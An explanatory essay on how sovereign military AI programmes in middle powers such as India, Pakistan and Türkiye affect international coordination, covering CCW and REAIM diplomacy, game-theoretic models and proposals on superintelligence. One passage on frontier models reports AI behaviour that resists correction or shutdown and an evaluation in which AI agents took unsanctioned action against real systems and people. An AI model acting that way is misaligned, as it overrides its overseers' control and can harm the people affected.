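# Sovereign military AI in middle powers and its effect on international safety coordination

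## Middle powers, sovereign military AI and safety coordination

Sovereign military AI is military AI that a state can build, run, change and keep using without permission from another state or a foreign company. Probably no state has it in full. India, Pakistan, Israel, Türkiye and other countries less powerful than the United States and China are building military AI for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence analysis to targeting and weapons, but most of them rely on foreign chips, cloud services, models or arms to do so.

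Over the same years, governments have been trying to agree on limits to the military use of AI, and researchers have proposed ways to keep the most capable AI systems under human control. Both efforts require coordination, meaning that states accept the same restraints and keep to them. Analysts disagree about whether more national military AI programmes make coordination harder or easier to sustain.

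### What counts as a middle power

Middle powers have no accepted definition or standard list, according to Toda Peace Institute's *The Role of Middle Powers in the Global Disorder* (2026), and published lists differ. Harvard's Belfer Center project *Middle Powers* studies thirteen countries, including India, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates but not Israel or South Korea. The Institute for Economics and Peace (IEP), a think tank that scores countries on economic capacity, military capability and influence over others, counted sixteen middle powers in 2024, up from nine in 1991. IEP's *The Great Fragmentation* (2026) includes both Israel and South Korea. India is harder to place because IEP's website, Vision of Humanity, puts it on a "great power trajectory".

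An older tradition defined middle powers by their behaviour, as "good international citizens" who uphold rules and institutions. Higgott (2026), in a brief for a Brussels research centre, argues that this picture was always overstated and is now out of date, since today's middle powers hedge between the major powers issue by issue. The older definition is also unsuitable here because it assumes that middle powers support common rules, and whether they do should be judged from the evidence.

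Writers on AI governance use "middle power" more narrowly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to places that host no developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, but still influence how others deploy and regulate those models. It treats France as a borderline case because the Paris company Mistral trains general-purpose models that fall short of the frontier on estimated computing power. This definition suits a study of regulation better than a study of armies, because a state can field formidable AI-guided drones without a frontier model.

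For military AI, it is most useful to define middle powers broadly, as states other than the United States and China with substantial military, industrial or diplomatic weight. Russia also fits this definition, but it makes more sense to count it as a great power. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis on a law and security site, groups it with the United States and China as the three big players in the diplomacy of military AI. The most important cases are therefore India, Pakistan, Israel, Türkiye, South Korea, Ukraine, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the Gulf states. Many scholars would rank France and the United Kingdom higher, since both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Ukraine is a less usual choice, included because of its use of AI in a major war.

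These countries do not form a bloc. Elbridge Colby, the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, has argued that middle powers lack any coherent basis for alignment, and GMF's essay collection *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* takes his remark as its starting point. Colby may well be right, but the countries are in a similar position, since each has enough weight to affect whether a rule on military AI holds and none controls the whole chain of technology behind its own systems.

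### The layers of a military AI system

That chain has several layers, and a state can control some of them while depending on outsiders for the rest.

| Layer | What it does | What an outsider who controls it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Carry out the calculations, both in the data centre and on board the weapon | Refuse to sell more; chips already delivered usually keep working |
| Data centre or cloud | Houses the chips that train models and run the large ones | Close the account |
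| Model | Turns images, signals or text into detections, forecasts or advice | Switch off access, if the developer runs the model on its own servers |
| Training data | Supplies the examples from which the model learns | Withhold it, leaving a model fitted to other terrain and other vehicles |
| Weapon or sensor | Carries the camera, radar or warhead | Hold back missiles, spare parts or permission to modify |
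| Software updates | Repair faults and adapt the system to new targets and jamming | Stop sending them, after which performance slowly decays |

A country might build a reconnaissance drone that uses a foreign chip to run a detection model, a program that marks vehicles in the camera picture. If the country's own engineers trained the model on their own footage, the country is sovereign in the model and data layers. The engineers can retrain the model and load the new version within days if the enemy starts hiding its trucks under nets, and no foreign company can switch it off. The country is still dependent in the chip layer, because a foreign government can block the sale of chips for new drones, though the drones already built will keep flying.

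Open-weight models are an important exception to the table. Anyone can download and run their trained parameters, so a developer cannot take a model back after publishing it. A state that builds on such a model can keep using the version it has without depending on foreign developers, though it still depends on them for the next one.

When governments talk about "sovereign AI", they usually mean something short of full independence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable and uses the term for strategies that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in its own interest. It recommends four: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, pool sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers. *Sovereign AI* (2025) expresses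 the same idea in a small formal model. It measures sovereignty as a function of four pillars, including computing infrastructure and control over models, and has a separate variable for openness that runs from 0, for a country cut off from the world, to 1, for a highly networked one. In the model, some dependence always remains, so the planner's problem is to manage it.

Making a chip takes many stages, none of which can replace another. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) identifies the firms that dominate them: the Dutch firm ASML in the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC in advanced manufacturing, a few Korean and American firms in high-speed memory, and NVIDIA in processors and their software. A country that designs its own AI chip may have replaced only NVIDIA. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical,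 and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that a second chip designer adds little security if both designers use the same factory. The United States has the same problem, since its chip designers rely on Asian factories.

The gap between middle powers and the two leading states is widest in frontier AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which draws on an index from the Center for a New American Security, the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all fifty of the highest-ranked foundation models are American or Chinese. Almost all other countries reach such models through cloud services and programming interfaces. Models that recognise trucks in drone footage are far smaller, and many states can train them. A middle power can therefore be close to sovereign in drone vision and almost wholly dependent in frontier AI,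 so a single overall judgement of its sovereignty is of little use.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and frontier models

Armies use AI in ways that go wrong differently, and a remedy for one use may do nothing for another.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The provisional wording that diplomats use, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is similar, but governments still argue over it. Some insist on the word "identify", arguing that a weapon must identify a target before it can select one, and that the definition might otherwise cover ordinary guided missiles. Most others reply that selecting already includes identifying, and that the extra word could narrow the rules too far. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, read the dispute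 as one about interests, since the definition determines whose weapons a future agreement would cover.

Autonomous weapons are dangerous because the person who launches one does not choose the specific strike. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Civilians may die as a result. A mistaken attack by a machine could also escalate a conflict between two hostile armies if the other side believes the attack was ordered.

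A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human, who decides. Because a person already approves each strike, a rule requiring human approval changes nothing. The value of that approval depends on how well the person can check the proposals, and an officer with a long list of them and little time has few ways to find the wrong one. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes exercises in which officials and outside experts worked through the buying and use of such systems. The exercises showed that accountability in practice is shaped by design choices, user interfaces and record-keeping, which a treaty can hardly specify.

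Military use of frontier models raises a third worry, because a general-purpose model can also be part of a targeting system. Schwab and colleagues list the risks that come with recent models: help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the ability to attack computer systems, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Evidence for the last risk includes a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute of nineteen cases, over ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Training builds such capabilities into the model, and every system built on it inherits them, so an army that adopts a model to summarise reports also acquires its hacking ability. Loss of control here means that the humans in charge can no longer correct or stop a very capable system.

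### Norms, compute governance and verification

Proposals for reducing these dangers ask states to coordinate in three ways.

Norms are shared expectations, legally binding or not, about what armies may do with AI. The leading proposal for autonomous weapons has two tiers. In the ICRC's version, states would prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. Other proposed norms go further. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes an expert commission's call for human responsibility from design through to use, and for a ban on AI authorising a nuclear strike. To the extent that governments honoured them, these norms would reduce unlawful killing by keeping the least controllable weapons out of use, and would make accidental escalation less likely.

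Compute governance means controlling or monitoring AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Frontier models take enormous numbers of chips, which few firms can make, so a government can restrict exports or cloud access to slow, monitor or attach conditions to the most dangerous work. Compute governance mainly aims to prevent loss of control of very capable AI and the misuse of such AI for weapons or cyberattacks. It is much less effective at controlling the truck-spotting model in the drone, which needs little computing power to train and less to run.

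Verification is checking, by inspection or technical means, that the parties to an agreement keep it. It reduces risk indirectly, because a government that can confirm a rival's restraint has less reason to break the agreement first or to rush an untested system into service for fear of falling behind. Limits on frontier AI between states that distrust one another are hard to imagine without verification. Each additional party with a serious AI programme would add laboratories, data centres and arsenals to check.

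### How the CCW and REAIM work

Talks on norms run mainly through two forums, neither of which controls chips or inspects anyone. The older is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties meet in Geneva. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the convention itself contains only general provisions, and five attached protocols set out the bans and restrictions on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States choose which protocols to join. Any party may propose a new one, and the parties review the convention and its protocols every five years. Campaigners for rules on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 laser protocol, which banned a weapon before anyone had used it.

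Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all parties, has led the CCW's work on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026 was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The chair keeps a "rolling text", a draft that changes as the talks proceed. Its wording stays provisional until the group agrees on the whole text, so a state can reopen a paragraph that everyone accepted a year earlier.

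Consensus in the CCW means that a decision passes only if no party objects. One government can block a text, but it often gains more by agreeing only if the wording is weakened. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how this happened at the November 2026 review conference, where a majority's proposal to "negotiate" a binding protocol was weakened overnight to a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument of undecided legal status.

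There is a reasonable case for the consensus rule, because limits on autonomous weapons mean little if the states that build them don't take part, and those states take part partly because they can block what they dislike. According to Just Security, this is why many military powers want the subject kept in the CCW and out of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote but whose resolutions do not bind members. Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the UN, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty can be strict, but it binds only the states that join.

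The CCW's other limitation is its scope. Its expert group deals with autonomous weapons, so decision-support software and frontier models in military use mostly fall outside its work. The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits to cover them. The first was held in The Hague in 2023, followed by Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Kenya plans to host the next in Nairobi in April 2027. Companies, academics and civil society groups take part alongside governments, which matters because private firms largely build the technology. Russia does not take part because the organisers stopped inviting it after its invasion of Ukraine.

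A REAIM summit produces a document that each government may endorse or ignore. The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action set out principles such as compliance with international law and safeguards against malfunction. No state can veto such a document for everyone else, and endorsing it creates no legal duty. The organisers hold regional consultations between summits, including five in 2025. Afina found that many of the states attending would rather hold intergovernmental talks inside the UN. The General Assembly has since arranged informal exchanges on military AI, held in Geneva in June 2026, where most participants favoured a new, permanent UN process. They have not yet agreed whether it would decide by majority or by consensus.

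## Three views of what the spread of military AI does to coordination

The argument over whether a UN process should decide by majority or by consensus is partly about how much say countries other than the United States and China should have. Analysts disagree about how coordination will change as more of these countries build military AI. Some expect every new programme to make common limits harder to agree on and keep. Others think middle powers can provide things that Washington and Beijing do not, such as neutral forums and pressure for testing. A third, more sceptical group thinks the two great powers will settle the matter whatever other countries do. Few writers hold only one of these views, and several make arguments that support another.

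### More rivals and more vetoes

At the REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". According to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn, he meant that governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves while adversaries press ahead.

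A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by breaking a deal, whatever the other does, although both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Suppose states A and B can each hold back, by fielding AI weapons only after testing and within agreed limits, or race, by fielding them as fast as they can. The payoffs below are illustrative. The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

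| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing, because A then has the better weapons. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore races either way. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Brekelmans named only Russia and China as fast movers and didn't blame middle powers, but the spread of military AI adds players to his game. Two states make one pair of potential rivals, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, but the ones that do are often linked. *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (Soliman, 2025), a policy note for the expert commission attached to REAIM, reports that India's army had more than 140 AI-based surveillance systems watching its borders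 with China and Pakistan in 2023. Any limit that India accepted because of Pakistan would also bind it against China. If India races because of China, Pakistan has a reason to race because of India, even if India and Pakistan could have agreed on a limit without China in the picture.

The uneven spread of military AI may also start wars. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that new strategic technologies have often set off dormant conflicts when some states got them before others. One side attacks while it has an edge, or the other attacks because it thinks it will soon lose its chance. Although Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow, doubts that middle powers can do much to shape frontier AI, he thinks a war between them could damage supply chains and upset a "shaky US-China peace".

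A prisoner's dilemma played once has no cooperative solution, but states face one another year after year. Suppose A and B both hold back until one of them races, after which both race permanently. Let δ be the weight a government puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. Holding back is worth 3 every year if both states do it. Racing first is worth 4 in the first year and 1 in every later year. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3, and most governments put more weight than that on the next year.

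The condition is much harder to meet if a breach can stay hidden. If B takes k years to notice, A gets 4 a year for k years, and holding back is worthwhile only if δ^k ≥ 1/3. A government that values next year at three-quarters of this year would keep the limit if its rival could detect a breach within three years, but would cheat if detection took four. Adding parties creates another difficulty, because states punish a breach by racing. If twenty states share a limit and one cheats, a state that races in response also threatens the eighteen that complied.

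Some researchers think the payoffs in the table are wrong for the most dangerous systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, is a trust dilemma because the race endangers even the winner. This would change both 4s in the table to 2s. A then does best to hold back if B does, and its only reason to race is fear that B will. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses game theory, and concludes that self-interest could push countries towards a moratorium. The prisoner's dilemma is probably the better model for drones, because an army gains from better targeting software. The trust dilemma fits very capable general-purpose systems, at least for governments that believe they could lose control of them.

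### How trust thins with numbers

The worry about numbers is that a limit is less likely to hold when more states must keep it. Suppose each state keeps a limit with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that all n states keep it is 0.95^n, or about 0.90 for two states, 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty. The 0.95 is only an illustration, but the decline is steep for any plausible figure. For twenty states to be as reliable as two, each would have to keep the limit with a probability of about 0.995.

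| States | All keep the limit, if independent | Lowest and highest possible, if not independent | At most one breaks it, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.95 | nearly 1 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0 to 0.95 | 0.74 |

This matters even in the milder trust dilemma. With those payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least an even chance that everyone else will. If a single racer is enough to break the deal, and A thinks each rival has a 95% chance of holding back, A holds back when it faces thirteen rivals but races when it faces fourteen.

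The result depends heavily on the independence assumption, as the middle column of the table shows. Suppose each state breaks the limit five per cent of the time. If they would all break it in the same circumstances, such as a world war, the chance that all keep it is 0.95 however many states there are. If no two would ever break it in the same circumstances, then with twenty states one of them is always in breach.

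Governments' decisions seem to move together. Dawn reports that several delegates in A Coruña said uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign, so one cause affected several governments at once. A common cause makes it more likely that every state complies than multiplying their individual probabilities implies. It also makes failure worse, because several states drop out together. The multiplication also leaves out contagion, since a breach by India would change the probability that Pakistan complies.

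The calculation also treats any breach as the end of the agreement, which is too strict. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty stayed in force after North Korea withdrew in 2003. An agreement among twenty states that could survive one cheat would hold with probability 0.74, though its survival would depend heavily on which state cheated.

The spread of military AI also makes it harder to agree a text in a forum that works by consensus, where one objection is enough to stop it. A government with its own AI weapons industry has more to protect and so more reason to object. CIGI lists Israel and other regional military powers, along with the United States and China, among the countries that refused to sign the A Coruña declaration. But JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the most important recent failure, in Geneva in November 2026,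 to opposition from the United States and Russia, not middle powers. More objections make little difference to a text that its existing opponents would have blocked anyway.

### What middle powers can bring

The more hopeful view starts with middle powers' record in diplomacy. The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits, and Canada helped to launch the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a forum on AI ethics. Soliman argues that rules written by the great powers alone would breed resentment and overlook the conditions in which armies are most likely to use autonomous weapons, often in poorer countries. He cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a warning, because a narrow group shaped it and it has adapted badly to new technology. He thinks India, Türkiye, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can mediate because they have advanced technology and ties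 with more than one major power.

Soliman also makes the bolder claim that middle powers can make a world with many centres of power "a stabilizing force rather than a chaotic free-for-all". Critics say such a world will fragment, but he expects coalitions to form and re-form around particular issues, competing interests to balance one another, and other states to line up against any state that acts alone.

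*The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* gives little evidence that middle powers restrain great ones. Its country studies describe investments, drone exports and careful hedging, and the clearest case of restraint is of a middle power, the Emirates, which pulled back from Chinese technology firms under American pressure. Soliman also acknowledges a scholarly argument that Türkiye's drone sales have a "trickle-down" effect, spreading the weapons to more armies. His claim may still be true of diplomacy, where a mediator needs only the trust of both sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) offers a theory of why that might be so. It argues that outsiders cannot easily see how an AI system works, and that "swing states" between the United States and China can use this to gain influence over governance. But it also finds that staying non-aligned has become harder, because trade, finance and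 technology tie every state to both rivals.

There is also a practical argument for sovereignty. Under an agreement on military AI, governments promise that their systems will behave in certain ways, and a government can only keep such promises about systems it controls. If its engineers have the model, the training data and the logs, they can test the system on their own terrain, trace a bad strike to its cause and fix the fault, whereas a government that buys its system has to ask the supplier. In *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, a commentary from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, Ariga (2026) worries about American allies in this position. Washington now promotes complete packages of cloud services, data systems and models for export, and allies who buy them depend on American updates and testing. These allies could field systems that have not passed the legal reviews and risk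 assessments they publicly support.

One objection is that control over a system lets a state test it but doesn't make the state want to. A state that owns its whole system can skip every test in a crisis, and no supplier could stop it. An American supplier may also test more thoroughly than a small defence ministry would. So sovereignty helps coordination only where the government already wants to be careful.

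Ariga's main argument is that countries in the AI supply chain have the leverage to attach conditions to their cooperation with the United States. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure that supply chain, from critical minerals and semiconductors to data centres and models. Ariga sees it as an admission that the United States can't build military AI by itself. South Korea and Japan process materials and design chips, and the Netherlands dominates the most advanced manufacturing equipment. Ariga suggests that the conditions include shared baselines for testing, auditing, documentation and incident reports. A system would have to meet these baselines before members of Pax Silica could buy it or before its developer could use shared computing power.

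A purchasing standard has two advantages over a treaty. It doesn't need the consent of every state in Geneva, and it applies before armies field a system, when the important design choices are still open. Ariga thinks most governance efforts come too late, after governments have chosen and bought the technology. The standard is also a way around a disagreement between two camps that, in Ariga's account, talk past each other. One camp measures success by how quickly it can field AI. The US military's 2026 strategy, for instance, calls for new frontier models to be in operational use within 30 days of their public release. The other camp measures success by legal compliance and safeguards, and a purchasing standard would bring those concerns into the first camp's decisions.

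Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that the dependence runs both ways. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, optics, wafers and high-bandwidth memory that the American industry cannot do without. Yet the paper advises against using these positions to apply pressure, because the United States could respond by putting licence conditions on advanced processors, tightening cloud contracts, imposing trade measures or using its security relationships. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which may never have been sent, warning that signing the Pax Silica declaration is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. A group of allies setting its own safety conditions might well count as such an initiative.

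The leverage is also limited to a few countries. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea hold parts of the chip supply chain that others can't easily replace. Pakistan and Türkiye do not, and their drones and targeting systems are among those that most worry people who fear the spread of military AI. Other countries could specialise, as Chatham House recommends, but most would need many years. A country can also lose what it builds, as Britain did when Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

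Countries with leverage may not use it for safety, either. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to exploit the United States' need for their help in beating China, and to give that help in return for a share of the gains. An ally that gains influence this way has little interest in ending the race, though the advice may be good for a country worried about being left behind.

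In 2025 Amadori and colleagues, from the AI safety groups Conjecture and ControlAI, made the much more drastic proposal that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone, superpowers included, from building superintelligence. A country that can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop it would usually ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty, which they call the "Vassal's Wager". They argue that this is a bad bet, because the superpower might lose control of its AI and the ally could do nothing about it.

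The coalition's members would control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. A country that pursued dangerous AI research outside the agreement would face targeted sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. They would act in unison so that no single country bore the retaliation. The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world economic output and world population. On rough current figures, the European Union and India together would just about meet both thresholds, while the rich democracies would struggle to reach the population threshold without India or another very populous country.

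As more countries joined, membership would become more valuable and staying out more costly, until a superpower might prefer joining to being the last one outside. Amadori and colleagues admit that timing is critical, because once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close, it may accept any temporary economic loss to get there, and sanctions will no longer deter it. By their reasoning, a coalition that takes a decade to assemble could be useless.

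### Whether the great powers decide anyway

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues against this line of thinking. Schwab and colleagues summarise his case as three claims about power. First, the EU's AI Act, the main attempt to regulate foreign developers from outside, has faltered because of delays and doubts about enforcement. Second, international texts can't bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Third, AI has become too prominent for outsiders to regulate technology companies quietly.

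Leicht explains that last point more fully in his own essay. European data protection law spread abroad because mid-level officials negotiated it before politicians paid much attention, and the compliance systems were in place before opposition arose. That approach works best the first time, and the US administration now watches for foreign rules that affect its companies. A developer that finds a rule burdensome can ask Washington for help. Leicht writes that the UN has no real power over an issue "if a major power doesn't want it to".

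The reach of European AI rules is still disputed. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documentation, so Europe's rules need not affect the model itself. They also report the opposite argument, that the safety measures in Europe's code of practice apply to the model, and that building a different model for each market would cost too much, so the European standard becomes the global one for companies that sign the code. If the second argument is right, Leicht has underestimated outside regulation, at least for civilian AI, since the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

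Leicht calls the proposal from Conjecture and ControlAI admirably honest about how much force would be necessary. But he thinks no government would accept a strategy with "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". The coalition's members would face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves. Each wants the others to impose sanctions on the United States while it keeps its own access to American chips and military protection, and Washington could offer that arrangement to any member it wanted to detach.

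He does think, though, that countries with strong positions in the semiconductor supply chain have "real leverage" and might use it to halt AI development if they felt threatened enough, although he thinks doing so would be economically suicidal. Together with his warning about dormant conflicts, this suggests that middle powers may be able to wreck a deal between the great powers even if they can't create one, which is close to what people who fear the spread of military AI believe.

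Leicht's position has also moved. In *The Race Worth Winning* (February 2026), Leicht and Ball advised middle powers to compete in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In June the United States cut off access to Fable 5, then the leading model, and Leicht argued in *The Moonshot* that if such decisions became normal, only a country with its own frontier system would be safe from them. He estimated that a coalition of democracies would need about 500 billion dollars over four years, more than half of it for about three million advanced chips and the data centres to house them. He thought the EU, Canada and Australia were the most likely founders, and doubted that South Korea, Japan or the United Kingdom would join reliably under American pressure. Leicht invites readers to take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan is absurd, but Reed, introducing an interview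 with him later that year, describes him as wanting middle powers to build frontier models together. If they succeeded, a deal between Washington and Beijing would no longer cover everyone at the frontier.

Schwab and colleagues accept that middle powers acting individually can't write treaties that constrain the leading laboratories, but argue that these countries can build evaluation bodies, incident-reporting channels and other machinery to support such treaties. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they surveyed yet imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. They also cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where it can build on existing institutions, which gives middle powers a reason to prepare now. CIGI similarly urges signatories of the A Coruña declaration to work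 out a code of conduct for autonomous weapons and preserve it until the military powers see its value.

If the great powers decide the outcome, it makes sense to start with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, gives the most detailed version of this argument. It proposes halting development beyond set limits on training, with the United States and China as the first members of an executive council. The council would be small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve changes, the same reasoning as in the arithmetic above. Other states would then join, attracted by security and access to AI infrastructure or pushed by sanctions. They would bear a considerable burden, since any cluster with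 more computing power than sixteen NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site.

The draft takes other countries into account. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. So the two great powers can start a deal alone, but it lasts only if they can bring in or suppress everyone else, and each new capable state makes that harder. This seriously qualifies the claim that the great powers decide the outcome whatever others do.

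Others want the two countries to negotiate over narrower matters. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urged President Trump to make an "AI deal" with China. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) argues that military AI is the most tractable subject for the two governments, because both want to avoid unintended escalation but differ on almost everything else about AI. Its examples include a collision between two countries' autonomous drone ships and an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a similar warning from American and Chinese specialists that a government might have only minutes to decide whether an AI system's interference with nuclear command was a deliberate attack. CNAS expects critics to object that China breaks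 bilateral promises, as its record on a 2015 cybersecurity deal suggests. It answers that talks can clarify how each side will behave without either giving up any capability.

The United States and China have made some progress on coordination. President Biden and President Xi agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2026, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, President Trump and Xi agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But neither government had explained how the commitment would work when Udinmwen (2026) wrote *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

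Even supporters of talks between the US and China often expect little from them. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts meet regularly to discuss testing and safeguards, with other countries joining later. These meetings would involve no bargaining and would not aim for a treaty or even shared norms. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) also supports talks, noting that China has begun to invest more in AI safety. But it rejects any trade of advanced chips for safety promises and calls a grand bargain "neither realistic nor desirable".

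Even if these writers are right that Washington and Beijing matter most, the two governments may still decide very little. A bilateral understanding would also leave many dangers untouched. It could keep a drone collision in the South China Sea from being misread, but it would do nothing about one over Kashmir.

### Five questions of fact

These writers disagree partly because they have different technologies in mind. Leicht, Amadori and colleagues, and Scher and colleagues write mainly about frontier models, whereas Brekelmans and Soliman are thinking of battlefield systems. But the disagreement also depends on factual questions that evidence can partly settle.

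1. How independent are the programmes? If India, Pakistan, Israel and the others can build and run their systems alone, there are many separate decision-makers and the arithmetic of trust is a real concern. If they depend heavily on American or Chinese suppliers, there are fewer than there seem to be, and the suppliers' governments have more control.

2. What happens when a supplier cuts off access? A state that has to stop or change its behaviour gives the supplier a brake, which could serve safety as well as rivalry. A state that switches to another supplier, or builds a replacement, takes the brake away and adds to the spread.

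3. How do middle powers vote on rules for military AI? If the states with the most advanced programmes oppose limits, spread really does add vetoes. Support from them would favour the hopeful view, although it would count for less if the United States, Russia or China defeated the text anyway.

4. Does control of chips survive the spread? Ariga's leverage and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues both depend on a small number of suppliers. Efficient models, home-made chips and systems that need little computing power would weaken both.

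5. Can verification work with more parties, and with some capable states outside the agreement? The repeated game shows why it matters, since a government that would keep a limit if its rivals could detect a breach within three years might cheat if they needed four. A state that never signs may not let inspectors look at all.

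## India and Pakistan: building at home and buying from China

India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, have long disputed Kashmir, and have set up military AI programmes since 2018. India writes much of its own software and buys weapons from several countries, while Pakistan gets most of its major weapons from China. In May 2025 the two countries fought for four days with missiles, drones and networks that combined data from many sensors. The fighting provided some evidence of how their systems perform and how much those systems depend on foreign suppliers.

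### India's programme

India's formal effort began in February 2018, when its Department of Defence Production set up a task force on AI under N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of the holding company Tata Sons. The task force reported by June and led to two new bodies, which Joshi (2026), in *AI in Modern Warfare*, dates to February 2019. The Defence AI Council gives strategic direction to the army, navy and air force, and the Defence AI Project Agency helps them carry out projects.

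The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the research arm of India's defence ministry, does much of the technical work. Its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics works on autonomous navigation, command systems and secure battlefield communications, and DRDO has since added laboratories for AI and cognitive technologies. In 2022 the defence minister launched 75 AI products, including speech transcription, intrusion detection and unmanned vehicles. State companies, private firms and universities had helped develop them.

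India's government earmarks ₹100 crore (one billion rupees) a year for armed-forces AI projects, according to CLAWS, a land-warfare think tank in New Delhi. That is roughly 11 million dollars, less than a thousandth of the record 18.7 billion dollars' worth of defence equipment India produced in 2025–26 (Kathju 2026). The figure probably leaves out laboratory salaries and any AI that arrives inside a drone or a radar, and so understates the effort. Still, this budget can pay only for modest software. The coalition frontier model that Leicht imagined would cost about ten thousand times as much each year.

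The Indian Army plans to fully integrate AI, machine learning and big-data analysis into its operations by 2027. The roadmap covers planning and command, surveillance, cyber warfare, drones and logistics, according to The Tribune's *India AI Summit gives a glimpse of artificial intelligence systems in use*. At the India AI Summit in February 2026, the army showed a cloud platform called EKAM that has no connection to outside networks, a portable AI computer for units without a link to headquarters, and a device that warns drowsy drivers.

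The 2027 target looks optimistic. CLAWS says the three services still have no common platform for sharing data, and that front-line units lack the computing power to run AI models without a distant cloud. Joshi explains that, without shared data, a model can't check the army's data against what the air force's radars have picked up. The problem is largely organisational. India's armed forces have seventeen separate single-service commands, and Tarapore (2026), in *Tactical Successes and Strategic Challenges in Indian Defense Policy*, describes how negotiations over merging them continued through 2025 without result. Even if the army meets its own target, it could still be unable to combine its data with the other services'.

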